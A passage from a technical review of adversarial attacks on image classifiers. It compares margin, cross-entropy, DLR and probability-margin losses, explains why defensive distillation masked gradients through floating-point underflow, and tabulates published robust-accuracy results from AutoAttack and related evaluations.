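| Targeted cross-entropy, from the logits | −0.991, 0.993, −0.002 | −1, 1, 0 |
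| Targeted cross-entropy, from stored probabilities | −0.991, 0.993, −0.002 | undefined or 0, 0, 0 |
| Margin loss, either form | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |

The margin loss puts the same weights on the same two logits in the distilled and undistilled networks, so if distillation only multiplied the logits, the attack would take the same steps and need the same perturbation budget. However, an attacker who wants an equally firm misclassification has to multiply κ by 100.

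A lead of 500 is much more than underflow requires, since dog's exponential rounds to zero once cat leads by about 104. Carlini and Wagner's average absolute logit of 482 is also enough if the logits sum to zero and the nine wrong classes have equal logits, because the true class would then lead by about 2,680.

Rounding can also distort the gradient's direction before the gradient reaches zero. Once cat's lead passes about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1, and the weight on its logit, p_y − 1, becomes zero. The wrong classes keep their tiny positive weights, and the sign step turns these into full-sized changes. Between leads of about 17 and 104, the attack therefore follows a gradient that raises the wrong logits but has no term for lowering the true one. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic, which can store exp(−500), would make the gradient in the example nonzero again but would not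 restore the missing term for cat.

Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic and reported that distillation reduced the gradients by factors of up to 10^30, which they took as evidence of a smoother network. On the CIFAR-10 network distilled at a temperature of 100, the average size of the gradient was below 10^−40 for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Many of these gradients were probably zeros, because 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10^−38 and some programs round everything smaller to zero.

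### Why the targeted form can survive

Targeted cross-entropy has its largest weight at the start of an attack, so it shouldn't suffer from underflow. A program can calculate it directly from the logits, as the logarithm of the summed exponentials minus the target's logit. For the distilled cat picture with dog as the target, the loss is 500 − 0 = 500. Its gradient is ∇Z_cat − ∇Z_dog, which is also the gradient of the margin loss. A program that calculates the loss this way can attack the distilled network without any change.

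If a program calculates the softmax first and then takes the logarithm, it stores dog's probability as zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Backpropagation then multiplies an infinite derivative by a zero one, and the result is not a valid number. Some programs avoid the infinity by replacing very small probabilities with a minimum, say 10^−7, but this makes the loss constant near the image, so the gradient is zero. The same attack on the same network can therefore succeed or fail depending on the order in which the program does the calculation.

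This probably explains why Carlini and Wagner found that Szegedy and colleagues' attack fails on distilled networks, even though it is targeted. They attribute the failure to gradients that round to zero, which is consistent with a loss calculated from stored probabilities. The attack worked once they replaced its loss with one based on the logits. They also suggest fixing the attack by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. In the example, this turns 500, 0 and −100 back into 5, 0 and −1. Cross-entropy then has the same relative weights as on the original network, and a sign attack takes the same steps.

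### Attacks that get through

The first successful attack came in July 2016, eight months after the defence, and it didn't use the margin loss. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, changed the saliency map attack so that it differentiated the probabilities after dividing the logits by T. They also made it pick one pixel at a time instead of a pair, using the rule

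largest value of 2 · ∂p_t/∂x_j − (sum over all classes i of ∂p_i/∂x_j).

The sum is always zero because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the pixel's value. The rule therefore just picks the pixel that most raises the target's probability.

Carlini and Wagner report that on an MNIST network distilled at a temperature of 100, this attack reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed an average of 36.4 pixels (4.7%). On an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images and changed 45 pixels. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. Still, undoing the scaling of the logits was enough to get past the defence.

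Carlini and Wagner tested the margin loss itself in their better-known paper, which followed in August 2016. They distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 100 and ran three targeted attacks, one for each of three distances, including L0, the number of pixels changed. All three attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the mean distortion on the ordinary network, then on the distilled network.

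| Dataset and distance | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 8.5 / 10 | 16 / 19 | 33 / 36 |
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 / 1.7 | 1.76 / 2.2 | 2.60 / 2.9 |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.23 / 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 5.9 / 7.4 | 13 / 15 | 24 / 29 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 / 0.002 | 0.013 / 0.023 | 0.019 / 0.038 |

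Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation "added almost no value", with slightly worse results for L0 and L2 and about equal results for L∞. This is fair for MNIST, where the distilled network needed 8% to 25% more distortion. On CIFAR-10 it needed 80% to 112% more under L2, and 77% and 100% more under L∞ for the random and hardest targets. These changes are still very small, at less than ten brightness levels out of 255, but about twice as large as on the undistilled network. Distillation may have made this network somewhat harder to fool, or the attack may have missed smaller changes that would have worked. With only one network of each kind, the difference could also come from chance in training.

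The L∞ figure of 0.002 for the easiest CIFAR-10 targets is almost certainly a misprint, though it also appears in the published 2017 version. It would mean that distillation made the network more than four times easier to fool. It is only half of one brightness level, but Carlini and Wagner rounded their images to whole levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by at most 0.002 gives an L2 distance of at most 0.11, yet their L2 attack, which looks for small L2 distances, needed 0.36. A value of 0.02 would fit the rest of the table better.

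Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The success rate of the saliency map attack fell quickly as the temperature rose, as it had in the original distillation experiments. The mean L2 distance that their attack needed stayed about the same, with a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and distance.

The margin loss also lets an attacker get around the defence without using gradients from the distilled network. The attacker makes adversarial examples on an ordinary network and uses them on the distilled one. A larger κ makes them more likely to transfer, because the target class's logit then exceeds the others by a wider margin. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the success rate rose steadily with κ and reached nearly 100% at a κ of about 20. When the second network was distilled, reaching that rate required a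 κ of 40.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, came closer to a sign attack. They minimised the margin loss without a distance term and kept every pixel within a fixed budget of its original value. They report 100% success on distilled networks. However, they used Adam with a change of variables that enforces the budget, whereas a sign attack would take equal steps and clip the image.

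The attack requires access to the logits, because taking logarithms of the probabilities doesn't work once they have rounded to zero. Liu and colleagues propose other methods for attackers who see only probabilities. One is to make the adversarial examples on a network distilled at a low temperature and transfer them to the network distilled at a high temperature.

### Disputes over what distillation stops

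Researchers disagree about several of the simpler attacks. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016), Papernot and McDaniel tested the single-step fast gradient sign method on all 10,000 MNIST test images with a budget of 0.3. The attack succeeded on 88.03% of images against an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against a network distilled at a temperature of 100. A distilled network like theirs misclassifies about 1% of the images with no attack, so an attack that changed nothing would score almost as high.

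Dividing the logits by T should repair this attack for the same reason that it repairs the others. Carlini and Wagner write that it doesn't, and that they cannot explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel for this result, but that paper describes no such test, so the origin of the claim is unclear. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because dividing the logits' average L1 norm of 482 by 100 gives 4.8, which is only slightly less than on the ordinary network.

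If the result is real, the weakness of a single step may partly explain it. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on an ordinary MNIST network, the targeted single-step attack succeeded for only 42% of random targets and none of the hardest ones, even with a search over budgets. A distilled network that curves slightly more between the original image and the boundary could resist one long step but still be vulnerable to many short ones. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

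The two sides also disagreed about the saliency map attack, though they were partly discussing different attacks. The original version differentiates the logits, but Papernot and colleagues differentiated the probabilities when they tested distillation, as they told Carlini and Wagner in private correspondence. The version that uses probabilities fails because of underflow. When p_t underflows to zero, its derivative with respect to the target's logit, p_t(1 − p_t), is also zero.

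Underflow doesn't explain why the version that uses logits fails, so Carlini and Wagner give another reason. This version measures how changing a pair of pixels affects the target's logit (α) and the sum of all the other logits (β). Among pairs with positive α and negative β, it picks the one with the largest −αβ. The attack thus treats all the other logits as equally important. If a change raises the target's logit by 10 but also raises the logit of a very unlikely class by 15, the attack rejects it. Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation makes this flaw worse because it makes the logits larger.

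Larger logits alone cannot have that effect. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100. Their signs stay the same and every product becomes 10,000 times as large, so the attack picks the same pair of pixels. In the example, the numbers become 1,000 and 1,500, and the attack still rejects the change. If the logit version fails on distilled networks, distillation must change the relative sizes of the logit gradients as well as their scale. Carlini and Wagner say that all earlier attacks failed, but they give no separate success rate for this version.

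Katzir and Elovici dispute that only a sophisticated attack can defeat defensive distillation. They credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with showing in 2018 that a simple targeted sign attack also works, and they set out to explain why. They picked two MNIST digits at random and trained a network to tell them apart, with and without distillation at a temperature of 30. The distilled network's logits were about 15 times as large. Distillation blocked the saliency map attack and both the single-step and iterative untargeted sign attacks, but not the targeted sign attacks or Carlini and Wagner's attack. They report the results as plots of the logits and give no success rates.

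Using two classes isolates the effect of rounding, because with only one wrong class the targeted and untargeted sign attacks would be identical in exact arithmetic. Katzir and Elovici expected the two attacks to behave alike and were surprised when they didn't. They attribute the difference to the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of the class used in the loss. This derivative is p_i − 1, which approaches zero when that class is the true class and −1 when it is the target.

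Katzir and Elovici also claim that distillation gives complete protection against untargeted attacks. This is true only of untargeted attacks that use a loss like cross-entropy. An attacker who would accept any wrong label can target one of them or use the untargeted margin loss. They write that Carlini and Wagner's attack has no untargeted form, but Carlini's code includes one. The attack's success depends on whether the gradient rounds to zero, and the attacker can choose a loss for which it doesn't.

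Their explanation of why the saliency map attack fails, even though it is targeted, has a similar problem. They say that distillation removes the gradient for the half of the attack meant to lower the true class. But in the version that uses probabilities, the gradient is also zero for the half meant to raise the target.

Their most ambitious claim is that any defence that blocks targeted attacks would also make the network impossible to train, because the attacks use the same kind of gradient as training does. The argument shows that a defence cannot easily remove the gradient, but not that following the gradient leads to an adversarial example within a small perturbation budget. Adversarially trained networks have usable gradients, and many attacks on them still fail.

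### Gradient masking and how to detect it

Defensive distillation became a standard example of gradient masking. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey by Akhtar and Mian, classifies it that way and mentions that Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to address its numerical instabilities.

Masking can distort a measure of robustness as well as a success rate. Papernot and colleagues estimated robustness from the share of input values that their attack had to change. On MNIST, that share rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at a temperature of 20, which they reported as a 790% increase. But the attack could change at most 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.3%. If they counted failed attempts at or near that limit, the measure mostly reflected how often the attack failed.

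Carlini and Wagner concluded in July 2016 that a defender whose network survives an attack should find out why the attack failed, since the reason may be superficial and easy to fix. In August they added a test that works even when a defence blocks gradients completely. The defender makes high-confidence adversarial examples on an unprotected network and checks whether they also fool the protected one, as they do when the defence is distillation.

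Looking at the gradient directly is quicker. SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for a software library that tests the security of classifiers, demonstrates this check on a distilled MNIST network. It runs an untargeted PGD attack with the library's default loss, an L∞ budget of 0.3, a step size of 0.005, 200 steps and no random start. The network classifies all three test images correctly both before and after the attack. The tutorial then plots the loss and the size of the gradient at each step to find out whether the steps are too small or the gradient is zero. It attributes the attack's failure to a saturated softmax.

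Replacing the loss with a difference of logits fixes the attack. With every other setting unchanged, accuracy drops from 100% to zero. This is the closest published test of the margin loss with iterative sign steps on a distilled network, but it covers only three images and one network. The tutorial's printed update also uses the gradient itself instead of its sign, although PGD under an L∞ budget normally uses the sign. Carlini and Wagner's larger experiments, which used Adam, are better evidence that the loss defeats distillation. Sign steps should work too, since they require only a gradient that isn't zero and points in a useful direction.

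The tutorial ends by running the same PGD attack, with the default loss, on the teacher network. The distilled network misclassifies all three of the resulting images.

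## Where the loss fails, and the losses built to replace it

Gradient sign attacks are now used mainly to test adversarially trained networks, which are trained on adversarial examples to resist such attacks. The tester fixes a perturbation budget and a number of steps, then reports the robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so when two losses give different figures, the lower one is closer to the truth.

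### The losses on the same networks

*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) compared cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin loss by a second difference of logits. It didn't test the plain margin loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* tested both that loss and a probability margin loss, which subtracts probabilities instead of logits.

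The two papers share five networks. Both used 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a budget of 8/255. The table leaves out one network because Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked it with five restarts. They used a single restart on the other four, and their results for cross-entropy and the DLR differ from the million-scale paper's by at most 0.09 percentage points, so the table combines results from both papers.

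| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Probability margin | DLR, several targets in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 70.28 | 68.18 | 68.23 | 68.00 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 73.48 | 71.54 | 71.61 | 71.39 | 70.73 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 44.06 | 39.63 | 39.59 | 39.34 | 38.81 |
| CIFAR-100, larger | 48.12 | 43.84 | 43.92 | 43.53 | 42.70 |

Cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness by about 2 points more than margin-loss attacks on CIFAR-10, and by over 4 points more on CIFAR-100. The three untargeted margin losses give estimates within 0.4 points of each other.

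The million-scale paper tested 29 networks from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. With 100 steps of ordinary PGD, the margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on 26 of them. Its average advantage was 2.0 points on ten CIFAR-10 networks and 2.9 points on eight CIFAR-100 networks. On eleven ImageNet networks, with a budget of 4/255, the average advantage was 1.0 point, but most of that came from one network that blends the outputs of two classifiers. On the other ten, the advantage averaged less than 0.4 points, and cross-entropy was slightly ahead on three.

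Cross-entropy also beats the margin loss on some older networks. In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (2023), Yu and Xu found that it did better on three of 19 CIFAR-10 networks, by up to 1.0 point, and on five of seven MNIST networks, by up to 0.24 points. Under an L2 budget, it did better on four of seven networks.

The choice of sign steps held up better than the choice of loss. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* kept the margin loss but replaced the sign steps with Adam on six of its networks. Adam made the attack weaker, raising robust accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points, at least with the one learning rate tested.

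### Aiming at several classes in turn

An untargeted attack with the margin loss moves toward the runner-up class, whose boundary may not be the nearest. The usual repair is to run the attack once for each wrong class t, each time maximising

Z_t − Z_y,

and to count the image as fooled if any run succeeds. Carlini and Wagner's targeted loss compares the target with the highest other class. Here any wrong answer is enough, so the target only has to overtake the true class.

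Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used the DLR loss to compare five random restarts of the untargeted attack with one targeted run at each of the nine wrong classes that had the highest logits on the original image. On all 24 CIFAR-10 networks tested with a budget of 8/255, the targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy, by a median of 2.75 points and a maximum of 12.5. On an ImageNet network, it lowered robust accuracy from 32.0% to 27.7%, even though nine targets cover less than 1% of the classes. On MNIST, however, the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine networks.

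Multiple targets also help the plain margin loss. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) report in *Imbalanced Gradients* that using multiple targets reduced the robust accuracy of a network trained with TRADES, a common form of adversarial training, from 55.07% to 52.61%.

In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's L∞ experiments with a single restart, the targeted attack took five to seven times as much computing time as the untargeted one and lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.8 to 2.2 points.

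### Logit scale and the difference of logits ratio

A defender can multiply every logit by a constant without changing any of the network's answers. Croce and Hein object that the margin loss changes with this constant, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. Their DLR removes the constant by division:

DLR = −(Z_y − max over i≠y of Z_i) / (Z_(1) − Z_(3)),

where Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. Doubling all the logits doubles both the numerator and the denominator. The attacker maximises the DLR, which is between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive once it is wrong.

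The objection is correct for cross-entropy, as defensive distillation had already shown. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network with very large logits and found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax made the attack work again.

Rescaling the logits does little to hinder sign steps on the margin loss, because it leaves the signs of the gradient unchanged. Rounding has little effect either, because floating-point numbers keep roughly the same number of significant digits whether they are large or small. In 32-bit arithmetic, the defender would have to push the gradient's magnitude above about 10^38 or below about 10^−45 to destroy the signs, and the attacker could respond by rescaling the logits. The danger is greater in 16-bit arithmetic, where magnitudes can range only from about 6 × 10^−8 to 65,504.

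Yu and Xu tested the same large-logit network using 100-step PGD with several losses. On most images, the network's highest logit exceeds the second-highest by thousands.

| Loss | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.30 |
| Cross-entropy | 79.12 |
| DLR | 45.10 |
| Margin loss | 40.07 |
| Best known result, from a set of attacks | 39.77 |

The margin loss came within 0.3 points of the best known result, despite the enormous logits. The DLR loss, designed to be independent of the scale of the logits, did 5 points worse.

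Yet the DLR helps on other networks. Across 43 networks and several versions of PGD, Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR and never more than 5 points better. With Auto-PGD, the average robust accuracy was 49.46% for the margin loss and 48.53% for the DLR. Scale is unlikely to explain the difference, since it doesn't affect sign steps.

The more likely explanation is that the DLR's denominator changes with the image, so it has a gradient of its own. For a correctly classified image, let s be the true class's lead over the runner-up divided by its lead over the third class. Apart from a positive factor, the gradient of the DLR is

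∇Z_r − (1 − s)∇Z_y − s∇Z_3.

The margin loss has the same gradient with s set to zero. The DLR moves part of the weight from the true class to the third class. If the logits are 10, 2 and 1.9, s is 0.988, so the attack mostly raises the runner-up relative to the third class and hardly lowers the true class. This can waste steps, because lowering the third logit from 1.9 to 0 improves the DLR from −0.988 to −0.8 while the true class still leads the runner-up by 8. Near the boundary, s approaches zero and the two losses give the same direction.

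Croce and Hein made the DLR part of AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. It consists of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR, an attack called FAB that looks for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as fooled if any of the four succeeds. The targeted DLR is

−(Z_y − Z_t) / (Z_(1) − (Z_(3) + Z_(4))/2).

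The loss includes the fourth logit because it would otherwise stay at −1 whenever the true class had the largest logit and the target class had the third largest.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks, and the reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Its four attacks failed on different networks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best of the four, while the targeted DLR attack was never more than 12 points worse. Square Attack did best on MNIST. On a CIFAR-10 defence that makes the network discontinuous, it reduced robust accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for the targeted DLR attack.

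### When one logit's gradient dominates

The gradient of the margin loss has two parts, one that raises the runner-up's logit and one that lowers the true class's logit. At some pixels the two parts have opposite signs, and the larger one determines the direction of the step there. When the larger part steers the attack in the wrong direction, Ma and colleagues call this imbalanced gradients.

The example has one input value, two classes and a budget of 2. At the starting point, increasing the input lowers both logits but lowers the true class's logit faster, so the attack increases the input. The network still classifies the input correctly after an increase of 2, although a decrease of 2 would have caused an error. The gradient is correct at the starting point, but the slopes change farther away.

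Ma and colleagues' repair, the margin decomposition attack, uses one part at a time before combining them:

- **First 20 steps:** maximise Z_r on one restart and −Z_y on the next, alternating between restarts.
- **Remaining 80 steps:** maximise the full difference, Z_r − Z_y.

In each stage, the step size starts at twice the budget and gradually falls to zero. The table gives robust accuracy on the four networks where the problem was worst, all trained for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

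| Training method | No attack | Margin loss | DLR | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25 | 73.12 | 52.87 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 69.56 | 51.82 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Bilateral | 90.73 | 61.50 | 46.36 | 39.39 | 36.61 |
| Sensible | 91.51 | 60.68 | 50.54 | 39.91 | 34.19 |

Attacks using the margin loss overestimated these networks' robustness by at least 25 to 37 percentage points. The multi-target version, which aims at every class in turn, didn't reliably fix this. It still left robust accuracy at 66.30% on the network trained by adversarial interpolation.

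The first three methods use label smoothing, which trains the network on labels that give every wrong class a small share of the probability. Ma and colleagues suspected that label smoothing was the cause, so they added it to standard adversarial training. It only made the network look more robust. Robust accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD with cross-entropy, but barely changed under margin decomposition, from 44.70% to 44.54%.

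Label smoothing may also explain why the DLR did much better than the margin loss here. Smoothing pushes the wrong classes' logits toward each other, which brings s close to 1. The DLR then puts little weight on the true class's logit. In the network that Ma and colleagues examined most closely, that logit's gradient was the misleading one.

Standard checks for gradient masking don't detect the problem. On all four networks, PGD did better than a single-step attack, an unlimited perturbation budget gave 100% success, and random sampling found nothing that PGD had missed. Adding restarts didn't help much either. With 100 restarts of 400 steps each, PGD still left the adversarial interpolation network with 70.70% accuracy.

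On ordinary networks, the gain from margin decomposition is harder to judge from this paper, because its plain margin attack seems weak. That attack left one network with 63.64% robust accuracy, whereas Yu and Xu reached 60.51% on what appears to be the same network, with the same loss, budget and number of steps. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* offers a fairer comparison, running each attack for 100 steps on 29 networks. Compared with PGD on the plain margin loss, margin decomposition lowered average robust accuracy by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. Part of this gain may come from the large, shrinking steps rather than from separating the two logits.

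### Changing the start of the search

An attack can also stall because its first steps lead to a poor region. Output diversified initialisation (ODI) uses random directions for the first two steps. It draws a random weight w_i for each class, moves the image to increase

w_1 Z_1 + w_2 Z_2 + ... + w_K Z_K,

where K is the number of classes, and then switches to the margin loss. A uniformly random start moves the pixels without regard to the network, whereas ODI makes a random change to the network's output.

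In Ma and colleagues' tests, ODI lowered robust accuracy 14 to 25 points further than the margin loss did on the four networks above. It used five restarts, but ordinary restarts helped little on these networks, so most of the gain probably came from the two diversified steps.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity found that the loss used at the start matters on more typical networks too. Their simplest attack uses cross-entropy for the gradient that Auto-PGD calculates before its main loop, and the DLR loss for the rest. Auto-PGD's first step is twice the budget, so this one gradient can move nearly every pixel to the edge of its allowed range.

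| Network | DLR throughout | Cross-entropy, then DLR | With extra early steps | Several targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 38.81 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.72 | 64.02 |
| TinyImageNet | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.40 | 31.28 |

The hybrid attacks take about as long as the ordinary untargeted attack. Reversing the order to use the DLR loss first and cross-entropy second was much worse and gave 69.55% on the first network.

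The "extra early steps" push the image away from the class with the tenth-highest logit until that class stops changing. They helped on all 12 networks tested, by up to 0.4 points. Al-Najjar and Jelasity don't explain why this works, and they tried only the tenth-ranked class. That class is the least likely one in CIFAR-10 but in the top 10% in CIFAR-100, so the rule works rather differently on the two datasets.

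Another approach is to alternate between several losses, as Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos did in an attack they proposed in 2022. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, their attack gave a lower robust accuracy than PGD with the margin loss on all 29 networks.

Restarts are less useful when they leave fewer steps for the main run. In the same paper, dividing 100 steps among five restarts of the paper's own attack raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points on all six networks tested.

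### Floating-point errors and an adaptive temperature

Yu and Xu argue that rounding weakens cross-entropy even when its gradient doesn't underflow to zero. To test this, they rescaled the logits at every step so that the highest exceeded the second-highest by a fixed amount T, then attacked with cross-entropy. The attack was strongest with T at about 1. It failed completely once T passed about 17 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103 in 32-bit and 744 in 64-bit.

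The complete failures are due to underflow. Rounding error probably doesn't explain the smaller differences at lower values of T, although Yu and Xu attribute them to it. In their own results, the attack's strength varied with T in much the same way at all three precisions. Rounding errors in 64-bit arithmetic are about 500 million times smaller than in 32-bit, so higher precision should have removed any differences caused by rounding.

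A simpler explanation is that rescaling the logits changes how cross-entropy weights the wrong classes. Yu and Xu's loss, called MIFPE, is the cross-entropy of the rescaled logits

T · Z_i / Δ,

where Δ is the current lead of the highest logit over the second-highest. The program treats Δ as a constant when it calculates the gradient, and T is about 1. This amounts to cross-entropy with a temperature that changes at every step.

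As the true class's lead over the runner-up shrinks, MIFPE gives the other wrong classes less weight relative to the runner-up. A class whose logit is 1 below the runner-up's gets 61% of the runner-up's weight when the lead is 2, but only 0.005% when the lead is 0.1. The attack therefore starts by averaging over many classes and ends by following the runner-up, as the margin loss does throughout.

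This would also explain a pattern that Yu and Xu observed in failed attacks with cross-entropy. The true class's lead quickly fell almost to zero and then stayed just above it, while MIFPE pushed the lead below zero on images where cross-entropy had failed. Yu and Xu attribute the stall to rounding errors that grow near the boundary. Ordinary cross-entropy would produce the same pattern if its steps kept favoring several wrong classes when crossing the boundary required favoring one.

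Whatever the reason, MIFPE lowered robust accuracy more than cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR did on every network in Yu and Xu's experiments. It beat the margin loss by 0.01 to 2.2 points on the CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget, and by 1.7 to 2.6 points on three ImageNet networks. The smallest gain was on the network with enormous logits. A floating-point repair might have been expected to help most there, but the margin loss had already avoided the underflow.

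### Differences between probabilities

The attacker maximises the probability margin loss, p_r − p_y. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* presents this loss as new, but it is the untargeted counterpart of Carlini and Wagner's candidate f2, with the sign reversed and the cut-off at zero removed. In their 2016 tests, f2 often failed to find an adversarial example.

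Sign steps don't depend on the size of the gradient, so attacks that use them no longer need the constant that Carlini and Wagner had to tune. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be less confident than standard ones. Yu and Xu measured the gap between the two highest logits on two such networks and found that it stayed below 1 on one and around 10 or less on the other. Both gaps are far too small for the probabilities to underflow in 32-bit arithmetic.

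The paper explains the probability margin loss by relating it to cross-entropy. The ordinary margin loss, Z_r − Z_y, equals log p_r − log p_y, which is the sum of an untargeted cross-entropy loss and a targeted one aimed at the runner-up class. The probability margin loss combines the same two gradients but multiplies the untargeted one by p_y and the targeted one by p_r.

Collecting the terms for each class gives the weights on the differences ∇Z_i − ∇Z_y:

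- **Runner-up:** p_r(1 + p_y − p_r).
- **Any other wrong class i:** p_i(p_y − p_r).

When the true class has a probability close to 1, these weights are close to 2p_r and p_i, so the attack follows untargeted cross-entropy with the runner-up's weight doubled. At the boundary, p_y equals p_r and the other classes have zero weight, so the attack follows the direction of the margin loss. MIFPE, the probability margin loss and the hybrid of cross-entropy and DLR therefore all use many classes early in the attack and few at the end. That may be why all three improve on losses that use many classes throughout or few throughout.

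The table averages the paper's results over its ten CIFAR-10, eight CIFAR-100 and eleven ImageNet networks. Every attack except AutoAttack used 100 steps.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 70.55 | 41.14 | 56.66 |
| PGD, DLR | 68.64 | 38.36 | 56.25 |
| PGD, margin loss | 68.58 | 38.21 | 55.63 |
| PGD, probability margin | 68.26 | 37.74 | 54.28 |
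| PGD, MIFPE | 67.67 | 37.12 | 54.22 |
| PGD, alternating losses | 67.65 | 37.14 | 53.85 |
| Margin decomposition | 67.60 | 37.05 | 53.93 |
| Probability margin with decomposition | 67.48 | 36.98 | 53.66 |
| AutoAttack | 67.40 | 36.82 | 53.54 |

With PGD, the probability margin loss gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the DLR and the margin loss on all 29 networks. The paper emphasises this result, but no loss in the table was best on every network. MIFPE gave a lower robust accuracy than the probability margin loss on 28 of them. The exception was the ImageNet network that blends two classifiers, where robust accuracy was 62.53% with MIFPE and 59.20% with the probability margin loss.

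The benefit of the probability margin also shrinks when the rest of the attack improves. Replacing the logit margin with the probability margin gains 0.3 to 1.4 points on average in plain PGD, but only 0.1 to 0.3 inside the decomposition attack.

None of the 29 results comes from a network with very large logits, where underflow should make the loss fail. Yu and Xu's tests of a related attack, GAMA by Sriramanan and colleagues, suggest that it would. GAMA also works with probabilities, and it beat the margin loss on 18 of 19 CIFAR-10 networks. On the other network, which has very large logits, GAMA left robust accuracy at 79.69%, while the margin loss lowered it to 40.07%.

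### Current use

AutoAttack is still a common benchmark for new attacks, but it is slow. On one ImageNet network, *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* reports running times of 22,328 seconds for AutoAttack, 742 for PGD with the margin loss and 718 for the probability margin attack with decomposition. The last attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on all 29 networks. The paper says it surpassed AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, but in the reported results it gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on only two and tied on the third.

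Combining attacks still helps. Adding a multi-target Auto-PGD attack to the probability margin attack gave robust accuracies 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's on every network, in about a quarter of the time. Running 17 attacks on each of the ten CIFAR-10 networks lowered the figures slightly further. The total reduction from AutoAttack's result was at most 0.18 points on nine networks and 0.99 on the tenth, which blends two classifiers. AutoAttack's figures are therefore close to the best available on most of these networks, though they are still upper bounds.

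Al-Najjar and Jelasity suggest replacing the untargeted DLR attack in AutoAttack with their hybrid attack. The benefit would be small, because AutoAttack already includes a targeted DLR attack. When they combined each untargeted attack with the targeted one, replacing the DLR with a hybrid improved the result by at most 0.03 points, and on one CIFAR-100 network it made the result about 0.1 points worse. The hybrids are more useful to a tester who can run only one untargeted attack.

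The plain margin loss also remains in use. The 2025 work on federated inference uses it instead of cross-entropy in PGD to get stronger attacks. The results on adversarially trained networks support that choice in most cases, but they also suggest that a single PGD run with this loss can give a robust accuracy 1 to 2 points higher than AutoAttack does on average, and much higher on networks with imbalanced gradients.

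The choice of test images can matter more than the choice of loss. The million-scale evaluation attacked five ImageNet networks on a million captioned pictures from the web. These had no ImageNet labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the network's original prediction. By this measure, robustness fell from above 59% on ImageNet's test images to below 19% on the web pictures. Robustness on the web pictures ranged from 20.3% to 29.5% under PGD with cross-entropy, from 16.9% to 21.0% under PGD with the margin loss, and from 16.3% to 17.6% under AutoAttack, which was run on a sample of 10,000. Many of the web pictures may show nothing from ImageNet's thousand classes, in which case the network's original prediction would be close to a guess, and a small change could easily overturn it.
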